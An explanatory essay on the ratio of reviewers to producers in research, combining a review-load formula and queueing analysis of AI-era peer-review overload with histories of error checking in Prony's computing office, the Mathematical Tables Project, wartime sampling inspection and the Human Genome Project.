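# How many reviewers research needs: ratios in past surges and at AI output speeds

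## How the number of reviewers depends on output

Organizations that produce research also need people who check it, direct it and decide what to accept. A producer is a person or AI agent whose calculation, experiment, paper or code goes to review. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as running experiments or writing code. A reviewer is anyone who judges a producer's work before others rely on it. The review ratio is the number of reviewers per producer, measured by headcount or, where stated, in working hours. The ratio needed depends mainly on how much reviewing each item gets and on output per producer, which is the number of finished items one producer delivers in a given time.

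### What each kind of reviewer catches

Checkers look for errors in finished work by recomputing, inspecting or testing it. They find wrong digits, misread instruments and programs that fail on unusual inputs, but they seldom ask whether the calculation was worth doing. A supervisor directs producers, handles the problems they bring and approves their results, and can therefore stop a bad method before the work is finished. The number of producers under one supervisor is the span of control. Editors choose what a journal or conference accepts, usually on the advice of referees, who are experts in the subject. Referees look for claims that go beyond the evidence and for results that are not new, but they rarely rerun the work.

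The kind of reviewer needed depends on the kind of error. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) distinguish four kinds of validity in computational physics: formal (equations, units, code syntax), numerical (convergence, rounding, random error), physical (conservation laws, agreement with observation) and what they call epistemic (provenance, novelty, rival explanations). Human and automatic checkers both do well on equations and numbers. Judging physical sense and novelty takes someone who knows the field, and Nee and colleagues judge that software helps least there.

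### The formula and a base case

Suppose that P producers each finish q items a year. An item may be a paper, a table of figures or a pull request (a proposed change to a body of code, which its author submits for approval before merging it). Each item gets k reviews of t hours, so a year's output takes P × q × k × t hours to review. If one reviewer can give H hours a year, the number of reviewers needed is

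R = Pqkt / H

and the review ratio is

R/P = qkt / H.

The second line does not contain P, so an organization that adds producers needs more reviewers, but the ratio of reviewers to producers stays the same. If each producer delivers more, the ratio has to rise by the same factor.

In a hypothetical organization, 1,000 researchers each finish 2 papers a year. Every paper gets 3 reviews of 8 hours each, and each reviewer gives 200 hours a year. The 2,000 papers need 6,000 reviews, which take 48,000 hours, so the organization needs 240 reviewers, or 0.24 per researcher. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the need to 480 reviewers but leave the ratio at 0.24. If the original 1,000 researchers doubled their output instead, the organization would also need 480 reviewers, but the ratio would rise to 0.48. At ten times the original output, they would need 2.4 reviewers per researcher.

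The two kinds of growth differ in practice because new researchers can also review, while extra output from the same researchers adds no reviewers. *Science Utopia* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a research community with language-model agents as authors and referees. When only the population grew, each active reviewer had 2.07 reviews to write, compared with 2.25 in the baseline. When rejected papers could be resubmitted, the load rose to 6.64. Resubmission works like a higher k because one paper needs several sets of reviews before it is published or abandoned. The simulated referees read only titles, abstracts and topics, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

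Output per producer has recently begun to rise in at least one field. Between January and August 2026, arXiv, a server for papers not yet peer reviewed, received 33.6% more mathematics submissions than in the same months of 2025, while the number of active authors rose by 17.2%, according to Nee and colleagues. Submissions per author therefore rose by about 14%. Their study design isolates an unusual jump in mathematics but does not show how much of it AI caused.

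The formula suits checkers and referees, whose work can be counted in items. A supervisor's hours depend on how many people need help and how often, so supervision needs a separate formula.

### Realistic values for reviews and hours

The base case has three reviews per paper because one reader misses most of what another would find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists scored the individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. A second human referee raised only 25.8% of the points the first raised.

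Extra reviewers also make the verdict more reliable, up to a point. In the model of peer review in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), the score from one full review has a correlation of only about 0.54 with the paper's quality. Averaging three such scores would raise the correlation to about 0.74 if reviewers err independently, but would leave it at 0.54 if they all make the same mistakes. Mistakes that several producers or reviewers tend to make together are called correlated errors, and they make agreement weaker evidence. The data behind the model cannot determine how much of the noise comes from such errors.

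*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) collects surveys in which reviewers recalled spending 5, 6 and 8.5 hours per review. An Austrian survey in *The political economy of academic publishing* found 7.35 hours, close to the base case of 8.

Reviewing for 200 hours a year would be a lot for an unpaid referee, but it is reasonable for someone for whom reviewing is a recognized part of the job. The Austrian respondents wrote about 7.55 reviews each in 2019, or some 55 hours of work. Respondents to the survey in *Scientific sinkhole* reported about six first reviews of 4 hours and three second looks of 2 hours, or 30 hours a year. With referees like these, the base case would need 1,600 people, more than the number of researchers whose work they review. Journals cope partly because several authors usually share one paper, which lowers q per head.

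### When work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it

Reviewers can keep up only while the hours needed don't exceed the hours available. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) writes this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time per item at the required depth, and C is the capacity. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines verification pressure from the same quantities, as claims per year times the time needed to check one, divided by capacity. When the pressure is above 1, the share of claims that can be properly checked is 1 divided by the pressure.

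Growth well above that limit is plausible. Elsevier's submissions rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and Springer Nature's by more than 30%, according to publishers' reports cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). If submissions in the base case rise once by 20%, to 2,400 papers a year, and the number of reviewers stays at 240, they still finish only 2,000. The backlog grows by 400 papers a year and after five years holds 2,000, a full year's work. A paper that joins the queue then waits a year before review begins, and the wait keeps getting longer even though submissions have stopped growing.

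Delay sets in well before capacity runs out, because papers arrive in bunches and some take far longer than others. For a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, queueing theory gives

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time to review one item and ρ (rho) is the load, the share of the reviewer's capacity that arriving work takes up. If an item takes a week on average, the waits are as follows.

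| Load on the reviewer | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 week |
| 80% | 4 weeks |
| 90% | 9 weeks |
| 95% | 19 weeks |
| 99% | 99 weeks |

Raising the load from 50% to 80% adds three weeks to the wait, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds eighty. If every review took the same time, the waits would halve but still climb just as steeply near full load. Pooling helps more, because when many reviewers can take any item, waits stay short until the load is very close to 100%. Expert reviewers are hard to pool, since a specialist in one subject cannot review work in another, and a pool of 240 may really be dozens of small groups with separate queues.

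At exactly 100% load, the queue has no stable length. *Analysis of temporal characteristics of the editorial processing in scientific periodicals* (2010) applied the same measure of load to journals and ruled out values above 1 (100%) for a working journal, because the queue would be endless. The 240 reviewers in the base case are therefore a bare minimum. The organization would need 267 to run at 90% load.

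### What gives way

More reviewers would relieve the overload, but only temporarily if output keeps compounding. Naito calculates that when the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. The supply of volunteer reviewers may even shrink. In Achim's model, referees give time in proportion to the scientific value they expect their reviews to establish. When papers are easier to produce, weaker authors can imitate stronger ones, so more scrutiny goes to weak papers. Past a certain point, referees stop giving more time and may give less. The published figures are consistent with a milder outcome, in which the number of willing referees holds up but doesn't grow with demand. Achim reports that in one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. The number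 of acceptances therefore stayed about level or rose slightly.

If output exceeds a fixed review capacity, an organization can only reduce coverage (the share of output that receives any human review), reduce depth of review (the time and scrutiny spent on each reviewed item), accept more delay, or limit the inflow. In the base case with 2,400 papers, it can leave 400 unreviewed, which puts coverage at 83%; cut each review from 8 hours to 6 hours and 40 minutes; let the queue grow by 400 papers a year; or turn 400 papers away.

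Delays in analysing software flaws for the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) eventually led to reduced coverage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, once aimed to analyse every publicly listed flaw and add details such as a severity score. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) cites agency figures showing that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST promised for two years to clear its backlog. In April 2026 it gave up, limited analysis to flaws that meet set criteria, and moved the old backlog to a category named "Not Scheduled", The Record reported. Rising volume was only part of the cause, since the backlog began with a lapse in funding.

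Depth is easier to give up because nobody outside the institution sees the loss. Research on patent offices, which Naito cites, found that when a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones. The loss can also be absent from an institution's own statistics, which include only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose that a tenth of papers contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of those. Out of 2,000 papers, they catch 120 errors and miss 80. If volume rises to 2,400 and the hurried reviewers catch only 50%, they still catch 120 errors but now miss 120 as well.

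Overloaded referees write worse reviews, so there is a case for deliberately leaving some papers unreviewed. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) models a lottery that removes some papers before review. If review quality depends strongly enough on workload, better decisions on the remaining papers outweigh the random losses. The lottery doesn't help if referees review six papers about as well as four, because it then discards papers without much improving decisions on the rest.

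Long waits for review reduce the inflow of papers by deterring some authors from submitting. According to Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, economics journals ration review with both time and money. In his July 2026 census, 113 of 500 journals charged a submission fee, as did 68% of the top 50. He explains that a fee at one journal may not reduce refereeing overall, because a rejected or deterred author tries the next journal down. Total demand for reports falls only if authors stop sooner or move to journals that ask for fewer reports.

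Limits on submissions per author act on the inflow more directly, and several outlets listed in Lawford (2026), *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, adopted them in 2026. arXiv, whose moderators screen papers without refereeing them, received 40,363 submissions in September and from 1 October allowed each submitter two a month. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced a yearly quota after its submissions tripled in a year. *California Management Review* already had caps, found them insufficient and added a fee. Lawford argues that besides reducing the number of submissions, a quota leads authors to send their best papers. That holds only if authors can rank their own work. There is some evidence that they can, since authors' rankings of their own papers at a large machine-learning conference predicted later citations better than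 the referees' scores did.

### Why headcounts mislead

The formula counts hours, while most published ratios count people. Aczel and colleagues estimated that journals used 21.8 million reviews in 2020, which took about 131 million hours. At their figure of 4.73 reviews per reviewer a year, some 4.6 million people did this work. At 1,767 working hours a year, it would occupy about 74,000 people full time. A ratio of reviewers to authors would therefore be about 60 times as high if it counted everyone who reviewed instead of full-time equivalents.

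Reviewers are also harder to count when producers do some of the reviewing. *Managing the Proportion of Testers to (Other) Developers* (Kaner, Hendrickson and Smith-Brock, 2001) describes a hypothetical software project with one tester and ten programmers, who spend 60% of their time for four months inspecting requirements and code for faults. During those months, the project has one tester to ten programmers by job title, but seven testers to four programmers by how people spend their time. In another of the paper's examples, which includes consultants, contractors and an outside test laboratory, companies could report anything from 1-to-10 to 10-to-1 for the same staff.

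Automated checks, such as tests that run after every change to a program or software that verifies a proof line by line, catch faults before the work reaches a reviewer. The review then takes less time, so t falls. *Test to Developer ratios*, a post on Microsoft's developer site, says the right number of testers "depends almost entirely on what the developers actually do about quality". Its author would happily be one of two testers working with twenty developers who test their own code well, but would rather be unemployed than join a much larger test team whose developers leave the bugs for others to find.

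A high ratio of testers to programmers can even be a sign of trouble. One of the 2001 paper's three authors worked on a project that ended with about three times as many testers as programmers. The programmers were short of time and knew there were many testers, so they stopped looking for their own mistakes, and the rate of new bugs rose sharply. Kaner and colleagues concluded that the way to fix very buggy code may be to freeze or shrink the test group and hire programmers to fix and test the existing code.

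## Checkers in human computing offices

Reviewers are easiest to count in work where every item has one right answer, such as a table of logarithms. Until about the 1950s, astronomers, navigators and engineers looked up such values in printed books because calculating them took too long. "Computers" were then people who did arithmetic for a living, and the figures each one produced in a day could be counted. One wrong digit spoils every calculation that uses it, and the user can't see that it is wrong, so the larger computing offices put a lot of labour into finding errors.

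### De Prony's office

In the 1790s, the French metric reform divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, which made existing trigonometric tables useless for the new system. Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who ran the national land-survey office, set out to replace them and extend the tables of ordinary logarithms to numbers up to 200,000, mostly to 14 decimal places. He couldn't expect to live long enough to finish by the older methods. He then came across Adam Smith's passage on the division of labour in pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

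His method reduced almost all the work to addition. In a table of cubes, for example, the gaps between neighbouring entries are the first differences, the gaps between those are the second differences, and the third difference is always 6. The top line of the table holds the value 0, a first difference of 1, a second difference of 6 and the constant 6. To get the next line, a computer adds each number to the one before it, which gives the value 1, a first difference of 7 and a second difference of 12. The line after that has the value 8, and further additions give 27, 64 and 125 without any multiplication. Logarithms have no constant difference, but over a short stretch they behave almost as if they did, so Prony's mathematicians supplied new starting numbers every 200 lines.

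*Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, a talk Prony gave in 1824, describes three tiers of staff. Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and wrote the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty computers, who needed only to add, subtract and write legibly, filled in the rest. Each computer did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day.

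The payrolls point to a much smaller office. Peaucelle (2012), in *Le détail du calendrier de calcul des tables de Prony*, found only about 15 computers working on the original calculation. The whole survey office, including draughtsmen and clerks, had 46 people in October 1794 and about 75 at its peak. Peaucelle also lists the name and function of everyone who worked on the tables in each of two periods.

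| Function | Original calculation, 1794–95 | Recalculation and checking, 1795–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematicians | 8 | 7 |
| Computers | 14 | 33 |
| Checkers ("vérificateurs") | 2 | 6 |
| Checkers per computer | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The lists cover whole periods, so some of the people on them overlapped only briefly or not at all. The checkers' row also omits some reviewing, because the mathematicians inspected the results as well as preparing the sheets.

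Prony said in 1824 that his staff did every calculation twice. By Peaucelle's dating, the office added the second calculation after finishing the first. It completed its first copy in March 1795 after nine months' work, then produced a shorter table for students that turned out to contain many errors. The errors raised doubts about the large tables, and in November 1795 Prony had his staff recalculate them on blank sheets. They compared the two copies line by line and recalculated wherever the copies differed. Sixteen of the 33 computers in this period were geographers whom the office had recruited to survey Paris.

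The recalculation and checking ended in February 1798, after 27 months with about twice as many people as the original calculation. Those figures imply about six times the labour. The true multiple is lower, since some staff were making other tables, many were often absent, and a government cut removed half the office in June 1797. Even so, the payroll ratio of 0.18 checkers per computer understates the amount of reviewing many times over, because the 33 computers were themselves repeating work to check it.

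Peaucelle thinks that Prony could have checked the additions far more cheaply by calculating the last line of each run directly. In the table of cubes, the entry for 7 should equal the starting value plus each starting difference multiplied by the number of times it has entered the running total:

0 + (7 × 1) + (21 × 6) + (35 × 6) = 343.

An error higher up the table normally carries down to the last line, so this one sum tests all the additions above it. On one of Prony's sheets, it would have tested about 200 lines of about five additions each. The computers also checked a sample of their own work, at every fifth or tenth line or less often.

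Checking also introduced faults. Lefort, who published a description of the tables in 1858, found from the manuscripts that the staff had sometimes made arbitrary corrections to stop errors from building up. At the end of some runs, for instance, they had replaced the last difference with the value that belonged to the next run. This removed the mismatch that would have revealed the accumulated error, but not the error itself. Lefort advised printing only 12 decimals and warned that even the twelfth could be off by nearly one unit. In another case, a mistaken correction made the logarithm of 3939 wrong from the third decimal onwards in one copy, while the other copy kept the right value.

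Printing added its own errors. In an earlier table from Prony's office, proofreaders found about 200 misprints, or 0.1% of the characters. The one surviving printed page of the large tables has 13 misprints in 7,700 digits, nearly 0.2%. Peaucelle estimates that, at that rate, the full set would have had about 20,000 misprints before correction. Prony obtained eight extra computers early in 1795 to correct proofs, and his printer planned to solder the type only after checking, so that he could replace single wrong digits.

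The large tables never went on sale. Prony blamed the printing contract and the collapse of the paper currency. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, argues that the currency crisis also helped Prony hide figures he knew were unreliable, and that he had lost his support in government by the time they were sound. This is an inference about motive, but the dates fit it, since printing stopped around the end of 1795, just as the recalculation was getting under way.

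### When two computers agree on a wrong answer

Duplicate calculation works well against errors that each person makes independently. Suppose each computer gets 1% of 400,000 entries wrong, which is 4,000 errors. If two computers err independently, both are wrong on only about 40 entries, and their wrong answers differ on most of those, so comparing the copies still exposes the error. But if a tenth of each computer's errors come from something both share, such as a wrong number on the worksheet, about 400 entries are wrong in the same way in both copies, and comparing them won't reveal those errors.

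The table of cubes shows how easily this happens. If the mathematician who prepares the sheet writes 2 instead of 1 as the first difference, two computers who add perfectly will both produce

0, 2, 10, 30, 68, 130, 222, 350.

The two sheets match even though every entry after the first is wrong, so the match shows only that both people added correctly. Prony's tables could have failed in the same way, because he gave his computers the starting numbers and, according to Peaucelle, nobody knows whether he had those checked.

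Giving the same sheet to a third or fourth computer would not help. In *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America, the historian David Alan Grier calls it a truism among applied mathematicians that different people using a common technique are likely to make the same mistakes. These correlated errors, described earlier, can also affect AI reviewers built on similar models. Checking the result by a different method does help. Multiplying 7 × 7 × 7 gives 343, which shows that the 350 at the bottom of both sheets is wrong.

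### The Mathematical Tables Project

Grier was writing about the Mathematical Tables Project, which opened in New York in 1938 as part of the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a US government agency that created jobs during the Depression. Arnold Lowan, a physicist, directed it, and Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics, ran the technical side. NIST, whose predecessor sponsored the Project, says it had a staff of 450 by 1940 and was the largest computing organization in the world. A Christian Science Monitor review of Grier's book on human computers gives a figure of more than 300 computers that year, half of them working with paper and pencil. Grier himself writes of 450 computers and 12 mathematicians, so the difference between counting all staff and counting only computers may not fully explain the gap.

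Few of the recruits knew much mathematics. Blanch's planning committee chose a method for each table, broke it into single arithmetic steps and laid these out on worksheets. Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) describes separate groups for addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a very small one for long division. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, only one or two people did division, and many of the computers did not understand negative numbers. The computers wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black makes black, that red plus red makes red, and that a sheet mixing the two colours should go to another group.

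Several layers of people checked the sheets. Rankin explains in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project* that the worksheets let computers check one another's results before a floor supervisor saw them. Blanch herself reviewed work after that. According to *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, the computers also passed finished calculations to a separate group for error checking. The senior staff kept the Project's few second-hand adding machines for calculating starting values and verifying results.

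The supervisors spent much of their time looking after staff. Ida Rhodes, a mathematician who had also worked as a nurse, helped Blanch with the mathematics and with checking the computers' work. Many of the computers had tuberculosis, polio, epilepsy or physical disabilities, and Rhodes recalled spending most of her days caring for them. She and Blanch started their own mathematical work in the evening, when everyone else had gone home.

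Neither NIST nor the NSA nor Grier's article gives the size of the error-checking group at any date or the number of people who read the printer's proofs. The only ratio they support is Grier's 12 mathematicians to 450 computers, about one to 38. That ratio is a poor guide to how many computers one mathematician can supply with work and check when speed matters. The WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible, so most of the computers worked by hand even though desk calculators were common. With calculators, fewer computers would have produced the same tables from the same plans.

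### The difference test

Since repeating a calculation could repeat its mistakes, Blanch had her computers take differences of the finished entries, then differences of those differences, and look for jumps. Prony had used the same property in the other direction, building the entries of his tables from their differences. In the table of cubes below, the entry for 4 should be 64 but reads 65.

| Number | Entry | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
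|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 19 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 38 | 22 | 9 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 | 31 | 5 |
| 5 | 125 | 91 | 36 | |
| 6 | 216 | 127 | | |
| 7 | 343 | | | |

The third differences should all be 6 but are 6, 7, 3, 9 and 5. Each depends on four neighbouring entries. The first is correct and comes from the entries for 0 to 3, so those entries are probably correct too. The four wrong differences come from the entries for 1 to 4, 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 4 to 7, and the only entry they all share is the one for 4. They differ from 6 by +1, −3, +3 and −1. A single wrong entry always produces this pattern in the third differences, multiplied by the size of the error. Here the error is +1, so the entry for 4 should be 64.

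Checking a table by differencing requires only subtraction, and the checker does not have to know what the table is for. The check takes three subtractions per entry, however hard the entry was to calculate. This saves a lot of work when each entry took long multiplications, but little when the table was built by addition, because the subtractions merely undo the additions.

Rounding limits how small an error the test can find. Each entry may be off by half a unit in its last decimal place, and the third difference combines four entries with weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1, so rounding alone can shift it by up to 4 units. The test can therefore easily miss an error of one unit in the last place. It also misses any error that runs smoothly through the table. The false cubes from the wrong worksheet (0, 2, 10, 30 and so on) have third differences of exactly 6 throughout, so they pass the difference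 test as well as duplicate calculation.

*A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) describes how Blanch's staff dealt with these gaps when preparing that table. They began with 18th-century logarithms that had taken Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery officer, six years to calculate. They added these together to get the logarithms of larger composite numbers and used a formula for the larger primes. They worked to 20 decimal places, where an error can be as small as a ten-thousandth of one unit in the sixteenth place. They took differences at that precision, then again after rounding to the 16 places they meant to publish.

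The staff also used sums to check many entries at once. Two volumes cover whole numbers, and the other two cover decimals from 0 to 10, which are the same numbers divided by 10,000. Each logarithm in one pair of volumes should therefore differ from the matching one in the other pair by 4 ln 10. The staff added up the entries in groups of ten and checked that matching sums differed by 40 ln 10. Each comparison covered 20 entries, though two opposite errors within a group could cancel out.

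Both checks could miss an error that ran smoothly through all four volumes. To catch such an error, the staff converted the values in A. J. Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica*, a British table of base-10 logarithms, and compared them with their own for the numbers from 10,000 to 20,000 and from 30,000 to 100,000. Thompson had not yet published the values between 20,000 and 30,000.

### Errors in the published tables

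The comparison with Thompson covered about 80,000 logarithms and found no error in either table. If one entry in 20,000 had been wrong, the comparison should have found about four errors. This is the best evidence on the Project's accuracy, because different people in different countries calculated the two tables. It tests only the calculation, so misprints could still have entered later. The NSA's history claims that users found few errors, if any, in the Project's publications, but gives no count.

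The Project's introduction listed 13 faulty logarithms in Wolfram's older table, most or all of them misprints. François Callet's table of 1795, which gave logarithms up to 108,000, soon had a reputation for accuracy, but in 1801 the English mathematician Charles Hutton listed six wrong values in it. One was the logarithm of 3939, the value that Prony's staff had miscorrected. Callet had drawn on Prony's manuscripts, so a mistake made during checking in Prony's office was printed in Callet's book. Six errors is only a minimum, since it counts only the known ones, but for a book of that size it is a far lower rate than the 0.1% to 0.2% of characters misprinted in Prony's proofs before correction.

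Prony's short table for students did much worse. He claimed that his staff had calculated it twice in nine days, without errors. But Peaucelle found that it took about 40 days and that the surviving manuscript has many corrections, often in the third or fourth digit. Callet's table covered the same material. Prony's was free, but only one person is known to have taken a copy.

### Whether the ratio held as the offices grew

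Prony's office is the only one with counts of staff by function at two dates. Its named checkers went from one for every seven computers to one for every five or six, while the number of computers more than doubled. Named checkers therefore kept pace with computers, but there were only two in the first period and six in the second, so reassigning a couple of people would change the result. Without counts of checkers for the Mathematical Tables Project, it is impossible to tell whether the ratio held there.

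Growth need not have strained these offices. Anyone who could calculate an entry could also recalculate it, so every recruit was a potential checker. Prony could move 16 geographers onto the work without training a new kind of expert. Output per computer also stayed close to a natural limit, about 200 finished values a day in his office. Production grew because the offices hired more people, which leaves the ratio R/P = qkt/H unchanged.

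Duplicate calculation has a further advantage if computers get faster. Checking an entry takes as long as producing it, so a quicker method of calculation also speeds up checking. If q doubles and t halves, the ratio stays at one recalculation for every calculation. That ratio is high, and it would not hold if a machine sped up the calculation while the checking was still done by hand.

The number of mathematicians hardly had to grow with the number of computers. Prony had eight mathematicians at first and seven later, perhaps because the starting numbers already existed. Blanch's dozen could supply work to hundreds of people because one set of worksheets served for thousands of entries. More entries of the same kind needed little extra expert time, but a new function needed more, however many computers were free. Blanch had to send assistants to the city's libraries to find a method, because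 the results she needed were scattered across astronomy, physics and electrical engineering. She then had to turn the method into worksheets and decide how to test the values the computers returned.

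## Checking a sample, from factory inspection to the Human Genome Project

The computing offices tried to check every entry, so their checking grew as fast as their output. A factory that makes thousands of identical parts can instead inspect a random sample and use the result to decide what to do with the rest. The number of inspectors can then grow far more slowly than the number of parts.

### A sampling plan for 1,000 parts

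In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out for the Bell System, the main American telephone company, how large such samples need to be. They published the results for general use in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941). A lot, in their terms, is a group of similar pieces that a supplier offers for acceptance at one time. An inspector draws a random sample from the lot and counts the defective pieces. If the count is at or below a set limit, called the acceptance number, the whole lot passes. If the count is higher, someone inspects all the remaining pieces and corrects or replaces every defective one.

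In Dodge and Romig's worked example, the lot has 1,000 pieces, and the buyer wants a lot with 3% defective pieces to have only a 10% chance of passing. Several combinations of sample size and acceptance number achieve this. Dodge and Romig choose between them by calculating how many pieces inspectors would examine when the factory is running normally, with 0.45% of pieces defective.

| Sample size | Defects allowed | Chance that a normal lot fails | Average pieces inspected per lot |
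|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The best plan is to sample 170 pieces and allow two defects. A lot with 30 defective pieces would put about five in the sample on average, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 10%. A normal lot fails 4.2% of the time, which adds an average of 35 pieces to the 170. The sample of 75 requires such a strict limit on defects that many good lots fail, and inspectors end up examining more pieces in total.

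The necessary sample barely depends on the size of the lot. For a lot of 100,000 pieces from the same factory, a sample of about 350 with six defects allowed gives the same protection. Counting the occasional good lot that fails, inspectors would examine about 470 pieces on average. Output is 100 times that of the original example, but inspection is only 2.3 times as high. In the formula R/P = qkt/H, the number of reviews per item (k) drops from 0.205 to 0.0047, which cancels most of the rise in output per producer (q). But a lot with 3% defects that slips through now carries 3,000 defective pieces instead of 30.

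The saving also depends on producers doing good work. If every lot of 1,000 were 3% defective, 90% of lots would fail and inspectors would have to examine 917 pieces per lot, about 4.5 times the normal number. An inspection department staffed for normal production would soon have a backlog. Dodge and Romig report that the prospect of paying for so much inspection pushed factories to control quality during production.

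As long as inspectors do remove the defective pieces from failed lots, customers are well protected over the long run. Very bad lots nearly always fail and get fixed, so mediocre lots send customers the highest share of defects. The average is worst when about 1.3% of incoming pieces are defective. At that level, some 60% of lots pass, and about 0.7% of the pieces that reach customers are defective on average.

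### Sampling in wartime procurement

Only a dozen or so American industries used these methods by 1937, according to a textbook history, *Chapter 1 Introduction Historical Background*. The US Army's Picatinny Arsenal had begun sampling in 1934, and in 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of tables for Army Ordnance, which bought the army's weapons and ammunition. American production of military aircraft rose from 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943, and the armed services trained their own and their suppliers' staff in the new methods.

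The Ordnance tables set an acceptable percentage of defective pieces and were designed for suppliers who would keep delivering lots. If a supplier's quality fell below the standard, inspection automatically became stricter, and the supplier bore the cost of the many returned lots. This moved part of the checking from the army to the producers.

Canadian inspectors faced the same pressure on labour. In *Recommended Applications of Quality Control Principles* (1943), the Ore Dressing and Metallurgical Laboratories in Ottawa said the main problem was measuring quality accurately enough with the fewest hours of work. At an arsenal in Toronto, usually more than 2% of the bodies for 20-millimetre shells were defective. The laboratories proposed that government inspectors examine 720 out of every 50,000 and return the whole lot if they found more than 21 defective ones. Under that rule, a lot with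 2% defective would pass about 96% of the time, and one with 4% about 8%.

The laboratories also proposed moving from full inspection to sampling in steps. Where measurements showed that a process was stable, inspectors could cut coverage from 100% to 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and finally 2%, waiting about two weeks between steps. At any sign of instability, they were to return to 100% at once and start again. A committee of inspection officers accepted most of the proposals but limited one, on reducing inspection where full checks found no rejects, to non-critical defects. It also arranged to run a sampling system alongside the regular inspection in Toronto to compare the results. These were plans, and they may have saved less labour than the laboratories hoped.

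Counts of inspectors per production worker from before and after factories adopted sampling are hard to find. Assembly Magazine reports, without giving a date, that the Hawthorne Works near Chicago, which made the Bell System's equipment, had more than 5,000 people in its inspection department. If the figure is from about 1930, when the works employed some 43,000 people, at least one employee in nine worked in inspection. There is no matching figure for a later year. Dertien's *Quality Control* (1958), a US Navy officer's guide for managers, says that factories set the ratio from experience and should review it as methods improve, but gives no typical value.

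Dertien also argues that sampling can measure quality more accurately than inspecting everything, because inspectors give each piece more attention and can use finer methods. He writes that many companies used samples to test how well their full inspection was working. The Human Genome Project used sampling for the same purpose.

### The accuracy standard for the human genome

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. Sequencing centres copied the DNA in long pieces called clones, broke each clone into short fragments, read the fragments by machine, and used software to assemble them into a draft by matching their overlaps. Staff called finishers then closed the gaps and resolved doubtful readings.

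The Human Genome Project's output was too large and too urgent for ordinary peer review. Felsenfeld, Peterson and colleagues wrote in *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* (1999) that the public databases were receiving about 3 million bases a week and would soon receive more than 10 million. Publicly funded laboratories were supposed to release data within 24 hours of producing it. Nobody expected other laboratories to repeat most of the work, although many would rely on it.

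The leaders of the project agreed that finished sequence should have fewer than one error per 10,000 bases and no gaps. Software supplied much of the evidence on accuracy. A program called Phred estimated the probability p that each reading was wrong and converted it into a quality score,

Q = −10 × log₁₀(p).

A score of 20 means a 1% chance of error, 30 means 0.1% and 40 means 0.01%, which matches the standard. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of errors, so a clone of 170,000 bases that all score 40 should contain about 17 errors. The scores cover every base and require no reviewer. But they can't show whether the software joined the fragments in the right order or left out a section, since both errors can occur even when every base is read correctly.

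Finding such faults was part of the finishers' job. *Assessing the Quality of Finished Genomic Sequence* describes draft sequencing as a streamlined production line and finishing as work that took judgement and repeated experiments. Even so, finishing capacity grew fast enough to raise the finished share of the genome from 25% to 99% between 2001 and 2003. The published quality assessments don't count finishers separately from production staff, so the ratio between them is unknown.

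### Outside checks on the sequencing centres

The National Human Genome Research Institute, the US agency that funded much of the work, wanted a measure of quality that did not depend on the centres' own software and finishers. After a small trial in spring 1997, it had centres check one another's work that autumn. They selected 37 of the 420 finished clones and sent each clone's raw data to two other laboratories. Those laboratories reassembled the sequence and went back to the DNA where they couldn't otherwise settle a discrepancy.

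One clone was a mix-up. Of the other 36, 22 met the accuracy standard even by the higher of the two checkers' error counts. The three worst clones contained almost half the single-base errors. Across all 36, the rate was between one error in 7,000 bases and one in 8,300, which fails the standard, but without those three it was 120 errors in 1.59 million bases, or about one in 13,000.

The checkers agreed on the broad quality of 28 of the 37 clones, but they often found different individual errors. More than half the single-base errors seemed to come from manual editing, and checkers could correct them from the original data. Felsenfeld and colleagues called the checking an enormous amount of work for centres already at peak capacity, and suggested setting up a specialized checking centre.

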